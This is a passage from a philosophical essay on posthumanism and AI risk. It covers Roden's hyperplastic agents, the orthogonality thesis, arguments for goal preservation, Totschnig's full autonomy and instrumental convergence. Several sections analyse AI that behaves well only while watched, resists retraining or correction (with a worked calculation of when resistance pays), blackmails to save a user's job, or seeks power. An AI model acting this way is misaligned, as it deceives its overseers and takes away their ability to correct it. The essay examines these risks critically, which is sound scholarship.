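Her past answers don't determine which rule she was following, and raising the limit from 57 to a million would only move the problem to larger numbers. According to Brandom, adding what she is disposed to do in future doesn't help either. People can't act against their own dispositions in the way they can break a rule by mistake, so a disposition can't be what makes an answer a mistake.

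Brandom answers that norms arise when creatures treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. For example, a ticket-taker gives tickets their authority by opening the door only to people who have them. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objects that this runs into Kripke's problem again. The ticket-taker's conduct fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter, but it may equally fit the rule that ticket-holders may enter if they were born within five miles. We could choose between the rules if the ticket-taker had thoughts about who is entitled to enter, but the theory is supposed to explain such thoughts.

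Brandom could fall back on the idea that behaviour follows a norm if a competent interpreter would read it that way. Roden then asks what makes something a competent interpreter. Brandom had raised the same difficulty for Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs if observers can predict it well by treating it as if it had them. Divine Curation's blog post *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel can be read as a reply.

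Roden calls the idea that interpretation determines meaning unilluminating, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. This is the right verdict, since a theory can be true of everything it covers without fully explaining how those things arose. Biologists could know that all mammals need oxygen before they knew how lungs evolved, because they had examined many kinds of mammal. The claim that every agent must give reasons, however, rests on one species that does so, and Roden's argument leaves its defenders without a theory that would justify extending it to other agents.

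### The hyperplastic agent

The hyperplastic agent is Roden's attempt to describe a being that would break the supposed rules. Such an agent could change anything about its own structure, down to the smallest detail, and remain an agent with the same power to change itself. Roden took the idea from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's speculations about the goals of intelligent robots.

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden imagines a hyperplastic agent that associates the taste of milk with unpleasant memories. A person might need hours of therapy to break this association, but the agent can find the pathways that link the taste to the memories and cut them. However, it would have difficulty knowing what else it had cut. The same pathways may have helped to sustain its wish to visit a friend.

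Whether the agent can work this out depends on how minds are related to bodies. Roden borrows Davidson's anomalous monism, which holds that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe Justin has been murdered. Some physical law covers what happened in her eyes and brain, but no law links blood in kitchens to beliefs about murder. This is because what we take Helen to believe depends on everything else she thinks, says and does, and we may revise our reading of one belief to make better sense of the others.

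With this assumption in place, Roden's argument runs as follows:

1. Each of the agent's beliefs and desires is some physical state, and the agent can alter that state so that the belief or desire is no longer there.
2. The agent does not alter itself at random. It wants changes that keep it alive, keep it hyperplastic and achieve whatever else it is after.
3. No law tells it which beliefs and desires a given physical structure will have.
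4. Rules of thumb from its past won't help, because they hold only for creatures whose design stays roughly the same.
5. So it cannot plan its changes in terms of beliefs and desires, and has to plan them in some other terms.

Ordinary psychology would not help a hyperplastic agent predict itself between changes. A person can assume that she will go on believing that Lima is the capital of Peru until she meets evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent's next adjustment might delete that belief regardless of the evidence. Other hyperplastic agents and human observers would be no better able to predict it. Roden concludes that talk of belief and desire would be useless for understanding such beings.

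Roden's conclusion depends on the assumption that minds cannot be reduced to bodies, so a reader who accepts reduction has no reason to accept the conclusion. If there were laws that let an agent calculate its beliefs from its circuits, it would look up the effect of cutting a pathway and carry on talking about beliefs as people do. Oddly, a philosophy designed to protect the ordinary picture of the mind makes that picture useless here.

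The argument has weak points even for someone who accepts Davidson's view. Davidson denies that there are *strict* laws, but there could still be rough ones. Roden's answer in step 4 (no rules of thumb) assumes that the agent changes a great deal and often. An agent that could rewrite itself might still leave most of its structure alone for a century, and rough rules would be usable throughout that time. It could also try each change on a copy, talk to the copy and adopt the change only if it liked the answers. The test would not reveal everything, but people make major decisions, such as whom to hire or marry, on worse evidence.

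It is also doubtful that we would have difficulty understanding the agent just because it has difficulty understanding itself. People work out what their neighbours want by watching what they do, not by inspecting their brains, and could do the same with a hyperplastic agent if it stayed unchanged for long enough. Roden allows that hyperplasticity is an ideal limit that worlds like ours may not permit, and offers it as a warning against parochial ideas of agency. It serves that purpose, but does not show that any such agent could exist.

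### What "uninterpretable" means

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden denies that posthumans could be uninterpretable in principle. He argues that if humans could never understand some being, however much they learned, this inability would have to be part of a human essence. He rejects essences, so he concludes that there is no fixed set of things beyond human understanding. Posthumans might still baffle the people of their time. But the technology that made them might also produce go-betweens able to think in both human and posthuman ways, which could make "Posthuman Studies" a real research subject.

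The later papers seem to contradict this, since they describe hyperplastic agents as uninterpretable. Roden resolves most of the apparent contradiction in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. He argues that creatures like us could not interpret these agents in terms of belief and desire, but that people might be able to interpret them if they learned to describe them in other terms, or altered themselves enough to do so.

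The reconciliation doesn't cover everything in *Disconnection at the Limit*, where Roden considers agents that people could not even recognise as agents. He sees a problem whether or not such agents are possible. If they are, the concept of agency applies to things we could never identify as agents, and if they are not, "agent" seems to mean only whatever people happen to call one. He concludes that philosophy has no principled way to tell when a disconnection has happened. This is much more pessimistic than the earlier position that people could study posthumans once they had arrived.

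A modest understanding of a machine may be enough to keep control of it. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares posthuman experience with that of the bat in Thomas Nagel's essay, which has a point of view that humans cannot share. People still know a lot about what bats will do. They know that bats hunt insects and avoid daylight, and they can put up a box that bats will use.

### The posthuman impasse

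Judging posthumans raises a further problem, which Roden calls the posthuman impasse. Human technology may produce posthumans, and the stakes for humans would be very high, so people ought to assess that prospect before bringing it about. But if posthumans were different enough, people could not assess it. The alternative, ignoring posthumans and considering only how technology affects humans and their slightly enhanced relatives, would be irresponsible.

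Roden illustrates the stakes with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which an economy of software agents trades too fast for conscious beings to keep up and grinds up inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross can stipulate as the author that this is dreadful, but people faced with real posthumans would find that harder to judge.

Roden's solution relies on diachronic emergence, an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property emerges diachronically if it results from a process over time and nobody can infer it from the starting state without letting the process run. After it has happened once, however, people can predict it in similar cases. Roden thinks disconnection is probably like this. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the effects of computing from George Boole's and Gottlob Frege's work on formal logic, and he sees no reason to think that forecasters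 today are better placed.

Roden concludes that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman, because they have an interest in assessing posthumans and can do so only once some exist. He also considers the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a possibly harmful activity. Its strictest form forbids anything with uncertain long-term effects, which would rule out almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A milder form asks for reasonable evidence of harm, but such evidence will not exist until a technology is close to causing a disconnection. Roden therefore thinks that sensible precaution is compatible with getting close enough to a disconnection to find that evidence.

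### When the experiment cannot be undone

The purpose of assessing posthumans was to decide whether to create them, so creating them in order to assess them makes that decision before gathering the evidence. Roden acknowledged this in 2018, writing that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman "without pre-empting our deliberation". An interest in knowing something is also a weak reason to act. For example, a chemist's interest in what a new compound does to people doesn't entitle her to add it to the water supply.

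Whether it is worth creating a new kind of being to learn how it turns out depends on whether people could still act on what they learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the being is as likely to turn out well as badly, and that a good result is worth 10 and a bad one −100. If people can reverse a bad result and lose only 1, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on average. If they can't reverse it, they learn the same thing but too late to act on it, and the attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45.

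Roden could answer that nobody can supply such numbers for posthumans. That is true, but then nobody can say the knowledge would be worth the risk either. He could also point out that refusing has risks too, since people already depend on technology and giving it up might be disastrous. This is a good argument against abandoning technology in general, but it does not favour making a self-sufficient agent over continuing without one.

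His conclusion still holds for small steps that people can reverse. A group might learn to think partly in a new format, keep its ordinary language and report back. Even then, as Roden notes, drawing on the critic Steven Shaviro, some knowledge changes the people who acquire it, including the standards by which they judge it. Volunteers who come back delighted might be right, or the procedure might have made them easier to please. A true disconnection is much harder to reverse, because beings that can live and reproduce without people do not need to accept human correction.

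The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that precaution assumes some control over the process. If new techniques come from many small and unexpected causes, as Roden argues in his book, people may not know which technology to stop. This also weakens Roden's advice, because people who cannot tell which technologies lead to posthumans don't know which ones to pursue to make them.

People can also judge some things in advance without understanding posthuman lives. Human extinction would be a loss to humans whatever the posthumans' inner lives were like. In *The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's book from Utopia or Dystopia, the reviewer complains that Roden offers no guidance on dangers that would end both the human and the posthuman future. The reviewer thinks that human moral experience should limit which posthumans people make, and that posthumans should at least suffer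 less than people do. He worries that the strangest ones will come from military or corporate competition, where the most resources go. He also doubts that posthumans would have to leave human society to become strange. If he is right, the impasse is less severe, because people may keep some power over systems that still depend on them.

### Reasons without morals

Even if bounded posthumanism is right and every posthuman can give reasons, that would not settle the moral worry. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out, an agent is not necessarily a moral agent. Roden's book describes moral autonomy as the ability to reflect on one's desires and principles and decide which to act on. On that account, posthumans who reflected better than people might be more moral. The reviewer thinks the account leaves out moral motivation and emotion. A confidence trickster can explain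 why deceiving widows is wrong, and deliberate carefully about it, without being moved to stop.

The objection is stronger against Wennemann than against Roden, who never claimed that posthumans would be good. It also separates being able to understand an alien mind from being able to trust it, both of which people want.

### AI trained on human text

Roden wrote these papers before programs trained on human text could hold a long conversation. Such programs seem to support the bounded view. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a chatbot that calls something red can add that the thing must be coloured, withdraw the claim when someone objects and explain why. If the first posthumans descend from systems like this, they will have started with human concepts, arguments and opinions. Wolfendale's idea of a species formatted by language would then fit them fairly well, except that they would not be a species.

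This makes extreme strangeness less likely at the start but doesn't rule it out. An AI that learned from human writing might later redesign itself, or design successors that had no use for English. It may also use human language only to deal with people, as a diplomat may speak French at work but think in another language.

The more important reply is that human-like speech need not come with human-like goals. As in Kripke's example, a long record of kind and sensible answers fits both the rule "help people" and the rule "help people while they are checking, and otherwise do something else". The two rules produce the same sentences as long as the checks continue, just as addition and quus give the same answers when both numbers are below 57. Training on human text makes an AI's sentences familiar but doesn't determine which rule it follows, and human text contains many examples of people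 who hide what they want.

In theory, people could have the same doubt about their neighbours, but they mostly dismiss it because their neighbours have bodies, needs and childhoods like their own. An AI has no such background. To tell which of the two rules it follows, people would have to put it in situations where the rules lead to different conduct, or examine its internal workings.

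## Whether an AI could have final goals of its own

No developer would write the rule "help people while they are checking, and otherwise do something else", so an AI that followed it must have got it some other way. There are at least five ways an AI could end up with a goal that nobody intended, and not all of them would give it an agenda of its own.

### Five origins of an unintended goal

People can state an instruction badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could neither eat nor hug his family. In Bostrom's AI version, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the planet and its people into paperclips. A human set that goal, so it isn't the machine's own agenda, however bad the result. If the machine worked for a long time to stop its programmers from rewording the order, that would be its own agenda, because nobody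 set that aim or would approve of it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells a harder case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Programmers tell a machine to maximise human happiness. The machine takes smiles as its measure of happiness and fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Because the machine chose that measure itself, the goal that guides its conduct is partly its own.

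An AI can also learn a goal by accident in training. Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to fetch red boxes, and the red boxes always stand by the door. The robot may learn to go to the door instead. Nobody can tell during training which goal it has learned, but when the boxes are moved, the robot still goes to the door. If such a goal keeps guiding a system's behavior, it is the clearest case of an AI having its own agenda, even if the system never rebels or reflects on its goals.

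An instrumental goal can become final. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, describes a way to make this happen deliberately. He imagines an AI with one part that wants only to survive and another, a simple monitor, that erases the first unless it makes progress on some task. Armstrong expects that if the first part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the task as its own goal, and the monitor would no longer be necessary. The same thing could happen without anyone intending it. An agent that gathers computing power for its work might keep gathering it after the work is done. That agent would have an agenda of its own, but a filing program that came to value tidy files for their own sake would not, since its users would be pleased.

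Goals can also drift, as they did in the self-copying probes that gradually stopped mapping the asteroid belt. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their own final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. A drifting AI acquires an agenda of its own once its goals have moved beyond anything people would endorse, and this may not happen at any definite moment.

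Finally, an AI might think about its final goal, decide that it was mistaken and choose another. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this full autonomy. It is different from having an agenda of one's own. A machine that gave up making paperclips to work on a cure for malaria would be fully autonomous, but most people would endorse its new goal. The warehouse robot has a goal that nobody gave it and that it did not choose. So even if no AI can choose its final goals, AIs may still have goals that people did not give them.

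### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". On this view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily see that a goal such as making paperclips is silly, though many people expect that it would.

The words "more or less" and "in principle" cover several caveats. Complex motives take up memory, so a very simple system may not be able to have them. An agent arguably has a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, which may take some intelligence. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked.

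Bostrom restricts the thesis to intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The hedonist would rather be in agony on a future Tuesday than have a slight headache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

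David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, which supports the orthogonality thesis. If Hume was right, no discovery could by itself give a machine a new motive. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have desires strong enough to override any motivating belief, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. It might also have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

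Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, any goal that an agent could feasibly work towards is the goal of some possible agent. In the strong form, this agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than agents with other goals. The argument for the strong form starts with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem, so there is no obvious reason for it to be worse at solving it.

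Armstrong defends a narrower thesis in three steps. It excludes goals that are too complex for an agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

1. Highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist in theory. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, works with any utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score. No real computer could run AIXI. But an agent like it could design a smaller machine that shared its goal and could exist in our world. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goal this design project would fail, and that a whole society working on it for a million years would fail too.
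2. If people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with almost any goal. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI could presumably have any goal that a person has had. Designers could then push further by rewarding extreme behaviour, combining agents or adding a monitor of the kind Armstrong describes.
3. The same holds for superhuman AI. Someone might reply that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals. Then almost every designer who tried to give a superintelligent machine some other goal would fail, even one who knew about the convergence and took precautions against it. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He also asks why accidents in design should push goals together and not scatter them.

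Armstrong accepts that the third step is weaker against an opponent who claims only that a few goals are impossible for an AI to have. The second step assumes that engineers could transfer a person's motives to a machine, which nobody yet knows how to do with any precision.

Even if all three steps succeed, they show only what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people switch from this modest claim to a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The complaint is fair where people do this. Engineers could build a bridge that falls down in the first strong wind, but that isn't evidence that they often will. In the five-step argument, orthogonality removes one reason for thinking that AIs won't have unwanted goals (step 2), namely that intelligence would correct such goals. It doesn't establish that AIs will have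 them, so the positive case has to come from the ways in which unintended goals arise.

### Whether intelligence brings better values

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second premise, orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does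 not follow.

Müller and Cannon give the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. Writers who fear AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. They argue that a program that can reason about its power supply as well as the board has the kind of intelligence that lets an adult playing against a child see that crushing the child is not the point of the game. They see no reason why such a program couldn't also reflect on its goal.

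In reply, the mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. He argues that a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that a human can, but that greater intelligence also protects an agent from false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that keeping promises is better, all else being equal, is false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go". If it means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program may accept the claim but not care. Häggström also rejects the distinction between instrumental and general intelligence, since he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

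Häggström argues that ethical insight would make a superintelligent machine behave well only if three disputed claims are all true: there is an objective morality, every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and every such agent that knows it is compelled to follow it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his own defence of stable goals partly assumes it is false. Even if it is true, people might not be safe. If the correct morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that followed it might convert human brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

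Müller and Cannon consider a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation. They answer that anyone who assumes such a machine is possible needs to argue for it, and that someone who does assume it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That is correct, but they also need to argue for their own view. They rely on the fact that humans sometimes revise their goals and act on the result, which does not show that every intelligent agent would.

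Müller and Cannon's charge succeeds against the two-premise version of the argument, which leaves out what a machine would do if it reflected on its goals, but it doesn't show that the machine would be safe. Arbital argues, against philosophers who define intelligence to include reasonable goals, that a machine able to enclose a star and collect its energy would be just as powerful if nobody called it intelligent. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

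Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. Goals that change on reflection might settle at one of a moderate number of points, rather than at a single point or just anywhere. Developers would then have to make sure that a machine started close enough to a good point.

### The argument for goal preservation

Many writers on AI risk think that a machine that reflected on its goal would usually decide to keep it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

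1. The agent has a final goal and rates possible futures by how well they fulfil it.
2. It chooses the action that it expects to lead to the best-rated future, and it does the rating with the goal it has at the time.
3. It can consider changing its goal as one of its possible actions and can foresee how it would behave afterwards.
4. In most situations, its present goal will do worse if it pursues a different goal later.
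5. So in most situations it will keep its goal, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it.

Suppose an agent rates futures only by the number of paperclips in them. If it keeps this goal, it has a 90 per cent chance of making 1,000,000 paperclips and a 10 per cent chance of making none because its factory burns down, which averages to 900,000. If it changes its goal to protecting forests, it will make only the 20,000 paperclips it needs for its forestry reports. It keeps its goal because 900,000 is more than 20,000. The forests it could have saved don't affect the choice, because it rates both futures by the goal it has now.

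Arbital gives a human parallel. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

Whether the agent would resist other people's attempts to retrain it depends on its chance of success. Suppose its owners decide to retrain it to protect forests. If it submits, there will be 20,000 paperclips. If it resists successfully, it can expect 900,000, and if it fails, the owners will scrap it and there will be none. With these invented numbers, resistance is worth trying if its chance of success is above 20,000 ÷ 900,000, or about 2.2 per cent. The owners could raise that threshold to 50 per cent by guaranteeing a total of 450,000 paperclips if it submits. So goal preservation gives the agent a reason to resist, but people may still be able to correct it if they can reliably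 catch it or offer it a good enough bargain.

Premise 4 says "most situations" because an agent's present goal sometimes favours a change. Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

- An agent may want others to trust it. It could adopt the keeping of its promises as a final goal, and let its partners verify this, in order to get deals that it would otherwise miss.
- Others may care what goals it has. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that demands that a paperclip maximiser take up the protection of ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maximiser counts the paperclips and rewrites its goal.
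- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
- Storing or processing part of its goal may cost more than that part is worth. An agent could delete a detailed preference about an event that will almost certainly never happen.

In all four cases, the agent's present goals give it a reason to make the change. The cases are exceptions to the conclusion, but the agent still reasons as premise 2 describes.

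The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. This answer saves the argument by making its first premise much harder to check. Both goals fit the same record of past behaviour, as addition and quus do in Kripke's example, so nobody could tell from that record whether the argument applies to a given machine.

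### Totschnig's case for full autonomy

The argument for goal preservation also assumes that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world. Totschnig attacked this assumption in *Fully autonomous AI* (2020). Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, while philosophers since Kant have more often meant the ability to "give oneself the law", or decide for oneself what to aim at. Totschnig argues that an AI could have full autonomy in this philosophical sense, though he doesn't claim that anyone can build such an AI today.

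Totschnig first considers two objections to goal preservation. One is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, for example by leaving politics to devote themselves to their families, so a machine might do the same. Defenders of goal preservation reply that evolution left human minds muddled, and that such people never had a single final goal. Häggström says much the same, and thinks that the people who come closest to a paperclip maximiser's dedication include the heroin addict who robs his mother. The other objection is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence, to which defenders reply that it may be a mark only of human intelligence. Totschnig grants that both replies have some force, and finds the objections inconclusive.

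Totschnig's own objection is that a goal depends on its owner's understanding of the world in two ways, the first of which concerns what the goal means. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether something with the right shape is still a paperclip if there is no paper left and nobody left to clip it. If a machine built to make paperclips decides that it isn't, the machine will stop long before it has used up all the paper and people. Defining the goal in precise technical terms may not prevent such surprises, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. Chemists once wrongly explained fire by a substance called phlogiston. Someone who received an old order to remove the phlogiston from a room would face a choice similar to the one judges argue about when they interpret constitutions. They could follow the order as its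 author understood it, and so give up, or do what the author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

The other way concerns whether the goal is worth pursuing. According to Totschnig, an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that the only reason to pursue a goal is that it serves some value, and it would drop a goal that served none. Its new goal would depend on where values come from. Philosophers have traced them to the objective world, to reason, to evolution and to the individual will, and Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal on any of these views. Today's self-driving cars aren't counterexamples, because they know only about traffic and so can't learn anything that would cast doubt on their goal.

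Totschnig concludes from this that people need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but also can't hope for a superhuman servant that stays loyal for ever. Pär Segerdahl, writing on The Ethics Blog, suspects that in correcting the paperclip scenario's projection of today's narrow machines onto future AI, Totschnig projects human beings onto it instead.

### Changing a goal or rereading it

A defender of goal preservation can answer that a machine which changes its mind about what counts as a paperclip still has the goal of making paperclips and has only reinterpreted it. Totschnig replies that if people can't predict the new interpretation, the machine is in effect deciding what its goal will be.

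An AI can keep the wording of its instructions while changing the goal, though not every reinterpretation does this. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to reduce infections, and the AI stops counting some bacteria after learning that they are harmless. Its new reading of the instructions still serves the hospital's purpose. Now suppose an AI ordered to serve humanity comes to believe that "humanity" means the capacity for reason, and that it has more of this capacity than people do. It can still repeat its orders word for word, but it now serves itself, and the people who gave the order get nothing they wanted from it.

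Totschnig's point about meaning shows that a machine's goals could shift in ways that are hard to foresee as it learns, but not that they always will. An agent that cares about what it now means by "paperclip" has a reason to stop its future self from reading the word differently, and it could store its current definitions and examples to help. Precise terms can also survive a change of theory. When scientists redefined the metre in terms of the speed of light, they chose the figure so that existing rulers would still be right.

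Totschnig regards his point about value as beyond dispute, but a machine could know that people justify their goals by their values without needing to justify its own. Arbital's paperclip maximiser evaluates actions only by how many paperclips they would produce, not by whether its goal is justified. It could still write an excellent essay on the source of value if that helped it make more paperclips. If a machine does pursue its goal for the sake of some deeper value, defenders can say that this value was its real final goal, and that the machine will preserve it. Totschnig could reply that a machine might discover a new value through reason or in the world. That reply returns to the problem of Häggström's Tall Order, whether such a discovery would move every intelligent agent.

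Some AIs might still treat their goals as needing reasons, particularly if they learned to reason from people. That possibility is enough to support Totschnig's main claim, that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI, but not his hopeful conclusion, because a paperclip maximiser that needs no reasons for its goal also remains possible.

A published commentary on his article, written from a computer science standpoint, describes a simpler way for an agent's goals to change. The argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent can predict how its actions will affect its goals. No agent can predict this perfectly, since a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. So an agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still change it by mistake. Real systems also save time by accepting a good enough option, and some treat a goal as a state to reach, such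 as having enough paperclips, rather than a quantity to increase without limit.

The commentary also questions how much full autonomy matters in practice. An AI whose fixed final goal was to serve humanity might make paperclips one day and switch to something more useful the next. Most people would call it fully autonomous, although its highest goal never changed. If people could supply the values by which an AI chose its goals, and could state them accurately, a fully autonomous AI might also be friendly. Totschnig might not call such an AI fully autonomous, because in all his examples the AI comes to its values by itself.

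### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Writers who predict that intelligent machines will protect their goals rely only on means-rationality. But an agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so abandoning it does not violate means-rationality.

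For example, a woman who intends to run a marathon and never trains is irrational in this sense. If she gives up the marathon, her lack of training is no longer a fault, because she never has the goal while failing to do what it requires. Keeping a goal usually does help an agent achieve it. Southan and colleagues deny only that an agent must keep a goal to be rational.

A commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, could not see how this was more than a debate over words. The commenter argued that the machines to worry about are those that want something the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder. Such a machine will refuse to change its goal whether or not philosophers would call the change irrational. The paperclip agent still has its old goal when it compares 900,000 with 20,000, so it uses that goal to decide.

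The commenter is right about any agent that fits premise 2, meaning one that rates the whole future by its present goal, but an agent can be means-rational without being designed that way. A taxi driver can be very good at reaching whatever address the passenger gives and not mind if the passenger names a different one halfway. An AI like this would be skilled at achieving its current goal and indifferent to whether it had the same goal tomorrow. Developers who want to be able to correct their systems have good reason to aim for such a design, though only experiments can show whether their training methods produce it.

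### Agents with more than one goal

Heylighen objects to the idea that an intelligent agent would have one overriding goal. Evolution has given animals many separate mechanisms that steer them away from danger and towards what they need. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. People have many such mechanisms, which often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint and later remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen considers this conflict an advantage, because each mechanism keeps the others from going to extremes.

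Heylighen also argues that an agent could not act if it judged every action only by its effect on a distant goal, because it would have too many possibilities to search. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The agent would have to search a far larger space than this. To act at all, it must be able to tell what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks this ability depends on having many values. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up such values from human writing and receive their goals from their users. He therefore thinks that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

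The chess example shows that no agent can examine every possibility, but not that an agent needs more than one final goal. A chess program aims only to win, and it beats every human player while ignoring nearly all possible sequences of moves. Heylighen would say that its shortcuts work only for chess, and he may be right that shortcuts for the whole world are much harder to find. But an agent could make many rough, local judgments about what is worth attention and use them all to serve one final goal.

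Heylighen also trusts human writing too much. He thinks it highly unlikely that the texts models learn from would include plans for murder, but crime novels contain such plans. A system that receives a goal from a user may also have learned other goals in training. Heylighen concedes that an AI might try to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss, although he expects safeguards to prevent this. Tests are needed to find out whether models do such things.

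He is more convincing about how these systems acquire their values. A program that learns from human writing takes in knowledge and values together, so its goals are unlikely to be as arbitrary as counting grains of sand. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which covers all possible agents, not only those that learn from people.

Having many goals would weaken the argument that an AI would try to preserve its goals. An AI that valued paperclips, honesty and its owners' approval might let its owners remove its interest in paperclips to gain their approval, or it might try to protect all three. Having many goals would not keep an AI under human direction, though. People also have many inconsistent goals, and they often pursue plans that others detest.

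### Permanent goals and insecure goals

If an AI preserves its goals, a mistake in them becomes permanent once the AI is strong enough to resist correction. Developers would have to find the mistake before then, and in the numerical example the agent needs only a small chance of success to make resistance worthwhile. A good goal would become permanent too, which could also be a problem. If people in 1800 had built such a machine and given it the best moral views of their time, it might still be enforcing them, and later generations could not correct or direct it.

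A fully autonomous AI might abandon a bad goal without help, but it might also abandon a good one, and its developers could not prevent this however careful they were at the start. People would need to keep the ability to correct the AI for as long as it ran. They could not count on its consent, because an AI that judged its own goals might treat their corrections as mere opinions.

An AI's goals might shift while it was still learning about the world and then settle, after which it would begin to protect them. Developers who tested it only at the start would approve a goal that it later dropped. By the time they discovered which goals it had settled on, it might already be able to stop them from changing those goals.

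## Whether most goals give an AI reason to seek power

People who don't know an AI's final goals may still be able to predict some of its instrumental goals. A detective who doesn't know where a fugitive is heading can still guess that he will want cash and a car. Many writers on AI risk similarly think that an AI with almost any final goal would want power. If they are right, the five-step argument doesn't need an AI with a strange final goal, because taking control away from people would be an unwanted goal (step 2) whatever final goal it served.

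### The thesis and the premises it needs

Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to gather computing power and other resources. He called these incentives "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which such an agent need not have. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Omohundro concluded that even systems with harmless goals could do harm as a side effect.

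Bostrom's version of 2012, which he named instrumental convergence, holds that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides goal preservation, he gives four examples:

- Survival. An agent can usually do more for a goal about the future if it is still around, though a program that can copy itself may not care about any particular copy.
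- Better thinking. More knowledge and intelligence usually lead to better decisions.
- Better technology. More efficient methods get more out of the same materials.
- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

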